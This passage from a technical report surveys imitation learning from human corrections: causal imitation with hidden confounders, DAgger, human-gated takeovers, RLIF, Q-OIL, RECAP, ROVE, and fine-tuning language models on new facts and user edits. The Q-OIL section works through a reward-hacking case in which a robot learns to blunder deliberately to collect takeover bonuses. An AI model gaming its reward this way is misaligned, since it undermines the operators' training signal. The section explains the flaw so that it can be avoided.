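*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual guarantees for imitation assume the expert and the learner have the same inputs. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) works out when a learner can do as well as the expert even though their inputs differ. The paper describes a task by a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. It defines imitation as possible if the recorded data determine a policy that performs as well as the expert in every world that fits the diagram.

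Let $A$ be the expert's action and $Y$ the result. For a single decision, imitation is possible if and only if some set $Z$ of the learner's inputs satisfies

$$Y \perp A \mid Z \quad \text{once the arrows leaving } A \text{ are removed.}$$

In other words, someone who knows $Z$ learns nothing more about the result from the expert's choice, apart from the effects of the choice itself. When this holds, the learner can copy how often the expert takes each action for each value of $Z$. The condition closely resembles the null hypothesis of ExpertTest, so the private information that makes a person valuable can also make that person impossible to copy.

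Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with drone videos of traffic. Drivers respond to the tail lights of the car in front, which the videos don't show. If the lights carry information about what is safe, a learner can't be sure of doing as well as the drivers. Copying the drivers' mixture of actions would work as well on average as the drivers' own choices if the lights influenced the drivers but had no bearing on the result.

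Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example with a car horn that the learner can't hear. Let $F$, $B$ and $S$ record whether there is a car in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In this artificial world, the horn sounds when an odd number of the three positions are occupied:

$$H = F \oplus B \oplus S,$$

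where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or". The right action is 1 when the horn sounds and 0 when it doesn't. The driver simply follows the horn and always earns a reward of 1.

A learner with cameras facing front, back and side also earns 1 without sound, because it can work out from the three positions what the driver will do. With only the front and back cameras, every possible policy earns 0.5. If the front and back are both empty, for instance, the right action is 0 when the side is empty and 1 when it is occupied, but the learner cannot tell which is the case. Adding either a side camera or a microphone would restore the full reward.

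The exclusive-or rule makes this a worst case. If there were a car to the side only 10% of the time, a learner without the side camera could earn 0.90 by always taking the driver's more common action for what it sees. Copying the driver's mixture would earn only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, because the learner would take the rarer action 10% of the time without knowing whether a car was there.

When a task involves several decisions, Kumor and colleagues work backward from the last one, replacing each of the expert's actions with the learner's. Failing to copy an early action may do no harm if the learner's later actions cancel the effect. But an early guess can also make a later action fail, even when the learner copies that later action perfectly. In one of their examples, the two actions succeed only in the right combination, and the first depends on a coin flip the learner can't see, so the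 learner again earns 0.5.

Giving the learner more inputs is not always safer, either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how an input can create a misleading link between two hidden causes. Suppose an alarm sounds when there is a leak or a faulty sensor. A technician resets the system whenever the sensor is faulty, regardless of leaks, but the records don't show when the sensor is faulty. A learner that uses the alarm to predict resets will reset the system more often during leaks, which could be dangerous.

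If a diagram fails these tests, imitation could fail in some world with that diagram, but not necessarily in a particular case. Zhang and colleagues show that the numbers in the recorded data sometimes rule out the worlds where imitation would fail.

### When the hidden fact shows itself over time

A learner that can't see a fact at the start may be able to infer it later from what happens. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study this with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. Each pull produces a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes false. The learner has the full history of pulls and signals, so it could find the correct lever by trying them all.

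In recordings of the expert, an earlier pull is strong evidence about which lever is correct, because the expert chose it. A learner trained on these recordings often treats its own guesses as the same kind of evidence.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and each of the four wrong levers 1.25% of the time, and the signal is right 80% of the time. The learner starts by pulling a lever at random and gets the signal "wrong", which is four times as likely if the lever is wrong as if it is correct. If the learner treats the pull as a guess, it calculates a 6% chance that the lever is correct. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it also counts the pull as evidence, because the expert is 76 times as likely to pull a lever that is correct as one that is wrong. The odds in favor of this lever over each of the others are then 76/4, or 19 to 1, which gives an 83% chance that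 it is correct.

Written out, the belief that $c$ is the correct lever, after pulls $a_i$ and signals $y_i$, is proportional to

$$p(c)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\, p(y_i \mid a_i, c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. That factor belongs in the formula when the expert made the pulls, and has to come out when the learner did.

In some of Swamy and colleagues' simulations, the learner trained on recordings repeated its first choice for all 2,000 steps, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes. Small changes in the error rates determined whether this happened. A learner that treated its own pulls correctly matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information. Developers of self-driving cars have reported that learned policies can similarly keep repeating their last steering or braking command.

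Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained on its own attempts can match the expert's average reward in the long run. This holds if the hidden fact stays the same throughout the episode, the history eventually reveals what the learner needs to know about it, and early mistakes are recoverable. They prove a much weaker guarantee for learning from recordings, and show that in some problems the learner never makes up for its early errors. Training on the learner's own attempts requires a simulator, a real environment to practice in, or a person to consult, as in DAgger, where an expert labels the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Because the guarantee concerns a long-run average, it offers little protection where the first mistake could injure someone.

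Another experiment used simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. The learner could tell whether it was running too fast or too slow. Adding the last five steps of history made the learner perform worse when it was trained on recordings, but not when it was trained with DAgger.

Recordings alone can be enough to remove a different distortion, caused by factors the experts didn't know about. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline experts who set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events. The ticket prices in the data also reflect operating costs that the experts didn't know. Their method can remove the costs' effect if it simply adds to the price and fades within a known number of steps. The learner still lacks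 the experts' knowledge of seasons and events, so it can only imitate their average decision given what the history reveals.

### Learning from rewards

With a reward signal, a score for how each attempt turned out, the learner doesn't have to rely on copying. The corridor robot would learn that steering around the cart at random scores worse than waiting, and it would go back to waiting. It still wouldn't learn which side is clear, so a reward can undo the harm from imitation without supplying the person's information.

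Weihs and colleagues combine imitation with learning from rewards. They train an auxiliary policy to predict the teacher's action from the learner's inputs. Where this policy predicts well, the learner mostly imitates the teacher, and elsewhere it learns mostly from rewards. On a set of simulated tasks, this worked better than imitation alone, rewards alone, or simpler combinations of the two. An engineer could train a similar policy to flag corrections that may depend on hidden facts, although it would also flag cases where people are merely inconsistent.

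Learning from rewards means letting the model try actions that may fail. That is easy in a simulator and usually unacceptable with patients.

### Recording what the person saw

If engineers can record the missing fact, they can add it to the model's inputs, but they need to attach it to the recorded corrections as well as supply it to the finished model. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) analyzes learners that receive a fact during use that was missing from their training data.

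Suppose a robot helps people dress after an injury to one arm, and the injured arm should go in first. The robot can tell which arm is injured, but its recordings of caregivers don't include that. They show only that caregivers started with the left arm 70% of the time. This could be because 70% of the patients had injured their left arm and caregivers always started with the injured one. The recordings would look the same if 30% had injured their left arm and caregivers always started with the healthy one. Unless the robot knows how common each injury was among the recorded patients, it could learn to start with the healthy arm. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that imitation can fail this badly when the mix of cases is unknown and the hidden fact doesn't affect how the situation unfolds. They also prove that a learner that also gets a reward signal can reach an optimal policy if the recordings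 include every kind of case it will meet.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a team at the robotics project Maniformer trained a two-armed robot on demonstrations by human operators. When the operators chose an arm using a cue outside the robot's recorded camera views, the robot chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the demonstrations included the search for the cue, the robot chose correctly every time.

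Engineers can also withhold the extra information from the person. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, trained small robots to push boxes into a bin. The operator recorded one set of demonstrations while able to see the whole workspace, and a later set while seeing only the video from the robot's own camera. Every policy trained on the later set performed substantially better. The size of the gain is uncertain because there was only one operator and each score averages three runs. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) offers an explanation: an operator may respond consistently to a cue, but the responses appear inconsistent when the policy's inputs don't include that cue.

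*RAIL* (2026) applies a similar idea to artificial teachers, by training the teacher to avoid situations that the student can't tell apart.

Restricting what a person sees has a drawback when their corrections also affect current decisions. A doctor who ignored the patient's history might produce cleaner training data for a model that reads only X-rays, but would treat the patient worse. The restriction makes sense for demonstrations collected only for training.

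### Facts a language model does not know

People who correct a language model often add facts that are missing from the model. Unlike the position of a cart, a fact such as someone's birthplace stays the same, so the model can memorize it. But learning it may damage the model's other knowledge.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, an older Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions into four groups, from "highly known" to "unknown", by how reliably the model already answered them, and varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions. When all the training facts were unknown, test accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped early, but 25.8% if it continued until the model had learned them.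 Filtering out the unknown facts reduced the drop in accuracy, as did changing their answers to "I don't know".

Imitation under hidden information is a natural explanation for hallucination after fine-tuning, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested it and found that something else caused most of the effect. Under this explanation, the writer knows the answer and states it confidently, so a model that doesn't know it learns to answer confidently anyway.

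They first reproduced the effect by training Qwen 2.5, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when they trained on known facts only. They then taught the model invented places in real countries, some with names like those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by at most 4 points with the codes. The names shouldn't have mattered if the model were mainly learning to answer without knowing.

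Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar entries in the model's memory. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan toward Greece. This kind of damage is easier to prevent than averaging over a hidden fact, because the model can hold both the old facts and the new ones. Adding a penalty for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of the model cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between words, also protected old knowledge, but the model learned almost no new facts. That would suit a company that wants to teach only a style or format. Both methods also reduced forgetting during training on ordinary instructions.

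The harm from training on new facts also depends on which known facts are in the training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. When every training fact of one type, such as what each person had studied, was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small set of new facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts late in training undid much of the damage. Someone who trains a model on corrections about a new product could therefore mix in examples about older products that the model already gets right.

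Training on reasoning comes closer to the corridor example. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model (the teacher) is given the solution to a problem and guides the original (the student), which is not given it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work that attributes failures in mathematics to the student learning an average of teachers that were each given a different solution. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a teacher that is given the answer no longer expresses hesitation in its reasoning, and the student learns to skip steps it still needs. An expert who replaces a model's faulty solution with a clean, finished one could cause the same problem.

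### What to do with each kind of correction

Before training on corrections, engineers can sort them by kind and work through these steps for each one:

1. **Ask what the person looked at,** ideally at the time of the correction. If the person can't say, give some of the same cases to someone who has only the model's inputs. If that second person makes the same corrections, the inputs were probably enough, and the corrections are suitable for training.
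2. **Record anything else the person used,** if a sensor, a form or a search log can capture it. Store it with each correction. Older corrections remain ambiguous unless someone can look up the missing fact.
3. **Supply the same information to the model in use.** If the information emerges only as the task unfolds, give the model the history and let it practice on its own attempts, where mistakes are safe.
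4. **Stop expecting transfer if nobody can record the information.** Leave those corrections out of the training data, or change them to an action that is safe without the missing fact. The corridor robot should learn to wait or call for help, and a language model to answer "I don't know". A person will still have to handle these cases.

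## Collecting interventions and training a robot on them

Even a robot with every input it needs can learn little from good corrections if they don't cover the situations it gets into. Its actions determine what it sees next, so one small mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple policy to copy a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The policy kept falling off the track. Recording more laps did not help, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., a policy that copied an expert planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from some distance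 away, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and a policy trained only on the expert's recordings makes a mistake on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, measured in the situations the expert gets into. In the worst case, its first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. A mistake can begin at any of the $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ steps. If a wrong step costs at most 1, the total cost $J$ therefore satisfies

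$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

For a 100-step task with a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 10 extra mistakes per run, and the worst case just described averages about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples that average, to about 18.8.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's answers in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

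1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, and keep the policy that performs best in testing.

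In early rounds, the expert can also control the robot at randomly chosen steps, because a poor early policy would make the robot spend time in states that a better policy would never visit.

The error argument now changes in two ways. First, $\varepsilon$ is the share of mistakes in the situations that the policy gets into on its own. Second, let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task, if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Imagine that the expert does the whole task, and then hands steps over to the policy one at a time, starting from the beginning. Each step handed over adds at most $u$, and only when the policy disagrees with the expert, which happens on an average share $\varepsilon$ of steps. Once the policy is doing all $T$ steps,

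$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes. If the expert could undo any mistake in 3 steps, the limit for the 100-step task would be 0.3 extra mistakes, and doubling the task's length would only double that limit. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the limit is $T^2\varepsilon$ again.

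The mistake rate may also be higher than before, because the policy must handle a wider range of situations. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose mistake rate is close to that of the best available policy on all the data collected. When no available policy can match the expert because the expert sees something the robot doesn't, as in the previous section, extra rounds don't remove the resulting error.

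In the racing game, 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., policies trained this way learned to get unstuck, because later rounds of data included what the expert would do when Mario was pressed against an obstacle.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

Labeling the actions a robot should take without controlling it is unnatural for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that drivers steer partly by how the car responds, feedback they don't get when their steering has no effect. If control switches at random between driver and policy, the steering seems to lag, and the driver may start to overcorrect. The driver's steering labels then become a poor guide to how that person would normally drive.

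In the human-gated version of DAgger, the policy drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. Only the person's actions during the takeover go into the training data. Most later methods in this section collect interventions in roughly this way. This approach requires someone to watch constantly and react in time, which rules out some tasks.

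Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated method on a road with stationary cars to steer around. In a real car with simulated obstacles, a policy trained by plain imitation left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated policy did neither. They caution that they had too little driving data for these differences to mean much statistically.

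They also used the timing of takeovers to estimate when the policy was unreliable. Their policy consisted of several neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the driver took over. They then used those measurements to set a threshold. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of runs that started below it. The timing of a takeover can therefore be informative even without a record of what the person did next.

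A drawback of human gating is that the person's actions enter the data only after something has gone wrong, so they teach the robot how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared these reactive corrections with proactive ones, made before the mistake. Across 120 successful runs of each kind, robots trained on reactive corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, while those trained on proactive corrections made 21. Success rate alone would not show this difference, because all of these runs succeeded.

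### What people do when they intervene

Anyone who trains a robot to copy interventions assumes that the person's actions are close to the best available. Many methods also assume that people take over because the robot's latest action was bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions. Eight people with experience controlling robots each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

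To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task until it performed well, then used its estimates of how far each situation was from success.

People took over when the robot's progress over the previous several steps had leveled off or reversed, even though its latest action was about as good as at other times. The action just before a takeover may therefore be no worse than the ones before it, and a method that attributes the problem to that action alone will often pick the wrong one. The timing of interventions is also hard to predict from progress. On held-out data, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the latest action identified 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct.

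This matters for earlier research because most teams develop their methods with simulated people. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six training methods using real supervisors, then using three kinds of simulated ones. The simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real people. One that reacted to the latest action made copying the corrections look better than it was with real supervisors.

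People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps left to the goal after it by the number left after the best action, so a perfect score is 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, a correction is somewhat better than what the robot was doing but far from the near-optimal target that plain copying assumes.

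The reference policy may underrate people's actions, because it can assign a low value to a sound approach that it never learned. But it was also used to score the demonstrations, so the gap between demonstrations and interventions is harder to dismiss. The participants also controlled the arm with a 3D mouse and two camera views, and might have done better with a more natural interface.

The third finding is that, in the same situations, the robot's final policy chose different actions from the supervisor's corrections, and these scored at least as high under the reference policy. Both approaches usually succeeded, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they were often different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The supervisor can't see the robot's whole plan and may correct it toward a different one, so a good correction can still be a bad training target.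 Even with nothing hidden from it, a robot that copies parts of both plans may end up with a mixture that works badly, like the delivery robot in the previous section.

### Three ways to use a takeover

If corrections are often poor targets, engineers can still train the robot on the fact that the person took over, or use the person's actions as suggestions.

| Method | What training does with a takeover | What it relies on |
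|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Copies the person's actions | The person acts well, and in a way that fits the robot's own plan |
| RLIF | Penalizes the robot's action just before the takeover | People take over more often when the robot is doing badly |
| Q-OIL | Gives the person's actions a bonus, so the robot tries similar ones | The person's actions lead somewhere useful, and a task reward shows whether they worked |

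*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on a self-driving car's brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to look for a policy that leads to as few takeovers as possible. Nobody has to define a reward for the task itself, and the robot can become better than the person who supervised it.

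In simulations, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, and its lead was larger when the simulated expert was less skilled. But the simulated experts mostly decided whether to intervene by comparing the robot's latest action with a better one, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real people don't behave that way. When four people supervised the robots in their comparison, RLIF failed to learn either of two tasks, which had limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. RLIF may still learn when people take over late, because reinforcement learning can spread the penalty back over earlier steps, but that probably takes more experience. It also depends on steady attention, since a tired supervisor who stops intervening gives the robot the same reward as a satisfied one.

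Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the person controls. Like many reinforcement learning methods, it uses a critic, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from an action. A critic normally scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the critic's own estimate for the next situation. When the reward includes the bonus, this calculation overrates the robot's mistakes that lead the person to take over, because it credits those mistakes with the bonuses that follow.

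Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of success by 10%. A good action leads to success on the third step, so it is worth 0.9², or 0.81. A blunder leads to a five-step takeover that ends in success on the sixth step, so it should be worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If each step of the takeover also earns a bonus of 0.1, a single critic adds 0.37 to the blunder's value after discounting, for a total of 0.96. This is higher than the value of the good action, so the robot learns to blunder and trigger a takeover.

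Q-OIL avoids this by using two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus to an action's immediate reward but takes its estimate of later reward from the task critic. In the example, the blunder earns no bonus of its own and scores 0.59, so the robot prefers the good action. If the robot ends up in the bad position, the person's action there scores 0.1 more than its task value, so the robot is more likely to try it. As takeovers become rarer, they make up less of the training data and the bonus has less effect. The robot's policy learns mainly from the optimistic critic and, to a small extent, by copying the corrections directly.

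With a bonus of zero, Q-OIL becomes an ordinary combination of copying and reinforcement learning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the bonus. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of 30 trials with Q-OIL and in none with the ordinary combination. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% and 30%, but from only ten trials each. In the backpack task, people controlled the robot for 18% of training with Q-OIL, compared with 25% with the ordinary combination.

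How much this helps depends on the quality of the corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the simulated tests with supervisors of different skill. When the supervisor was perfect, most methods did well and copying was competitive. As the supervisor got worse, Q-OIL did better than the other methods. A team whose operators have precise controls and agree on a strategy may therefore lose little by copying them.

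Corrections can also be turned into preferences or commands. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the robot's policy unchanged and uses interventions as preferences to steer its choices while it runs. Average success on four tasks rose from 69% to 78.5% with ten intervention episodes per task, and to 90.5% with fifty, although the last ten episodes added only 1.5 points. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns each physical correction into a short command such as "move right and forward". One part of the system learns from the movements, and another learns to adjust the robot's actions in response to the commands.

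### RECAP and the robot's own practice

A robot gathers much of its experience while nobody is correcting it. RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains on that experience as well as on demonstrations and interventions. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

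The robot first attempts the task many times, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes. The researchers then train a value function $V$, which looks at the current situation and predicts how many steps remain until success, as a negative number. Failed attempts get a large negative value. For actions that take the robot from step $t$ to step $t+N$ before the task ends, the advantage is

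$$A = V_{t+N} - V_t - N.$$

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 40. The robot has made 60 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +10. If the second prediction had been 70, the advantage would be −20.

RECAP turns this number into a text label and adds it to the model's input. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to produce the recorded actions given the label, so it can learn from bad attempts without treating them as examples to follow. When the robot is at work, the engineers set the label to positive.

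RECAP makes an exception for human corrections and always labels them positive. A clumsy correction with an advantage of −20 gets the same label as an excellent one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and expect it to learn speed and finer details through practice. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, 30% of takeovers moved the robot away from its goal, so RECAP's rule could add a good deal of noise to the labels, at least where the controls are awkward.

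Amin, Aniceto and colleagues compared the final model with one that had learned each task from demonstrations but not yet from its own attempts. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour and about half the failure rate. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

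None of these comparisons isolates the corrections. Three of the experiments state which kinds of data each of the two rounds added:

| Task | Runs without a takeover, per round | Runs with corrections, per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | 0 | 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt, collar up | 600 | 0 | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 | 360 | Twice as many successes per hour |

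Box assembly had the largest gain in speed, but it is a different and longer task, so the table can't show how much of that gain came from the 360 corrected runs. Measuring that would have required training another box-assembly model on the same amount of practice without corrections (a later section covers such control arms). The two folding experiments show that a robot can improve a great deal without corrections.

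It still needed people to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and the value function learned from their judgments. In the folding experiments, these outcome labels were the main thing people contributed after the initial demonstrations. A team with limited staff time might therefore get more from judging many attempts than from correcting a few, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

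### Learning from clumsy corrections

Corrections are especially uneven when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, studied a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator in a motion-capture suit and a VR headset has to match the robot's pose, often when the robot is already close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back, or need time to adjust before they make progress. The team calls this the "adaptation stage" and the useful part that follows the "recovery stage".

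The researchers used human-gated DAgger to train one policy to copy the interventions, and it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. It also moved hesitantly, as the operators had. In this report's terms, the transfer was negative on this robot, although the operators had kept going until each task was complete.

ROVE uses a value function and advantage labels much as RECAP does, with two main changes. First, when a person prevents a failure, ROVE places the penalty for it at the end of the adaptation stage. The value function adds up all later rewards and penalties, so it scores the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling as steps toward a failure, and only the recovery as good.

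The second change makes the value function optimistic. Several attempts in the data may pass through the same near-failure, some with a good recovery and some without. An ordinary value function learns the average outcome, which is too low if a good recovery is possible. ROVE penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so its estimate leans toward the better outcomes in the data. It also trains the value function on videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which contain recoveries that robots rarely produce. ROVE then labels each correction by its advantage, so a correction can be labeled bad.

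Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard (7 more successes with 20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (9 more with 30 trials per policy). ROVE also did better on average than a version of RECAP trained on the same robot data. That comparison doesn't show whether labeling every correction positive is a mistake, because the two methods also trained their value functions differently. This version of RECAP also had an advantage over the original because it labeled only the part of each correction after the adaptation stage as positive.

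Another test on the whiteboard task supports leaving out the adaptation stage. The team moved the penalty from the end of that stage to the moment of takeover, so the operator's fumbling counted as part of the recovery. With the other settings unchanged, success fell from 65% to 50%. Both figures are below 80% because this test calculated advantages over a longer horizon, which itself reduced success. The drop is only three trials in 20, which is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the poor result from copying everything.

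### Keeping the whole run or only the corrections

An intervention usually covers only part of a run, so engineers have to decide what to do with the rest. Human-gated DAgger discards the robot's own steps. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Pixel-UMI* on two long tasks, folding a cardboard box and putting a jacket on a hanger.

The robot first learned from people who did the tasks themselves while wearing a headset and grippers like the robot's. These demonstrations recorded where the hands went but not how hard they pushed, and the resulting policy made little progress on either task. Operators then corrected the robot as it worked, and the researchers kept 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds. After each round, they trained new policies from scratch.

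| Training data | Progress at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and whole corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Demonstrations and corrections only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Whole corrected runs only | – | – | 73.4% |

The scores are the average share of the task completed, with harder stages counting for more. Training on corrections alone produced most of the improvement, but training on whole runs added another 10 points after two rounds. Every run in the data ended in success, so most of the robot's own steps were probably good. The runs also recorded actual robot commands, which the demonstrations lacked. But whole runs contain more data than corrections alone, and Liu and colleagues did not match the amounts, so some of the 10 points may come from the extra data.

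Each round also let the robot get further before it failed, so operators could correct later stages of the task. DAgger was originally designed to do this, and Liu and colleagues expect longer tasks to need more rounds. Policies trained on whole corrected runs did well even without the demonstrations, but operators could collect those runs only because training on the demonstrations had first produced a policy worth correcting.

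Training on more of a run does not always help. Operators often keep control for a while after the robot has recovered, and *AutoIntervene* (2026) argues that training on this extra stretch dilutes the correction, because the policy can already handle that part of the task. This may be compatible with the result from Liu and colleagues, who trained each new policy from scratch, so it had to learn the easy parts again. A team that updates an existing policy needs less data on those parts.

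Keeping the whole run also keeps the mistake that led to the takeover. A method that copies everything then trains the robot to repeat that mistake. This harm did not outweigh the benefits in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it could matter more when mistakes take up much of a run. RECAP and ROVE can keep the same steps and label them negative.

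## Learning from edited text, corrected labels and overridden forecasts

Outside robotics, most corrections leave a record of the input, the model's output, and the version a person changed it to. The output may be a document, a label or a number. Each case usually stands alone, so one bad output doesn't lead the model into unfamiliar situations as it would with a robot. But engineers still have to decide what to infer from a change, and training the model to copy it is again only one option.

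### Three ways to read an edit

Suppose a user asks a language model for an email to a client, then rewrites the draft's greeting and cuts a paragraph. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses $x$ for the request, $y$ for the draft and $y'$ for the edited version, and compares three ways to train on such edits.

The simplest way to learn from an edit is to treat the edited version as a target. Training then maximizes $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, where $\pi(y' \mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing the edited text $y'$ itself, given the context $x$. This works well if users fix everything that needs fixing. If they fix only the worst problem and send the email, the model learns to write half-fixed emails. In Misra and colleagues' theory, the outcome depends on $\gamma$, the smallest chance that a single edit produces the ideal text. A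 model that copied the edits perfectly could still keep up to $1-\gamma$ of the original model's distance from the ideal, or 70% if $\gamma = 0.3$.

An edit also shows a preference, because the user presumably thought $y'$ was better than $y$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on preferences, maximizes

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

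where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The edited version only has to be better than the draft, not ideal. But the formula rewards a wider gap between the two, whichever way each of them moves. If training makes the edited version half as likely and the draft a tenth as likely, the formula counts that as progress.

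The third reading treats the amount of editing as a penalty. Engineers train one model to predict how much a user would change a draft, then use reinforcement learning to produce drafts with little predicted editing. The predictions may be poor for drafts unlike any in the data. The amount of editing is also a crude measure of how serious a mistake was. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" takes one keystroke, while turning a paragraph into bullet points takes dozens. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) therefore counts the content a clinician would have to add or delete, which at least ignores changes in wording.

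Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings but found the third too hard to implement. A language model played the user, with hidden preferences such as "brief" or "second person narrative" that depended on the kind of article. Thorough users applied all their preferences in every edit, and partial users applied a random few. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, as a fraction of the draft's length.

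| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
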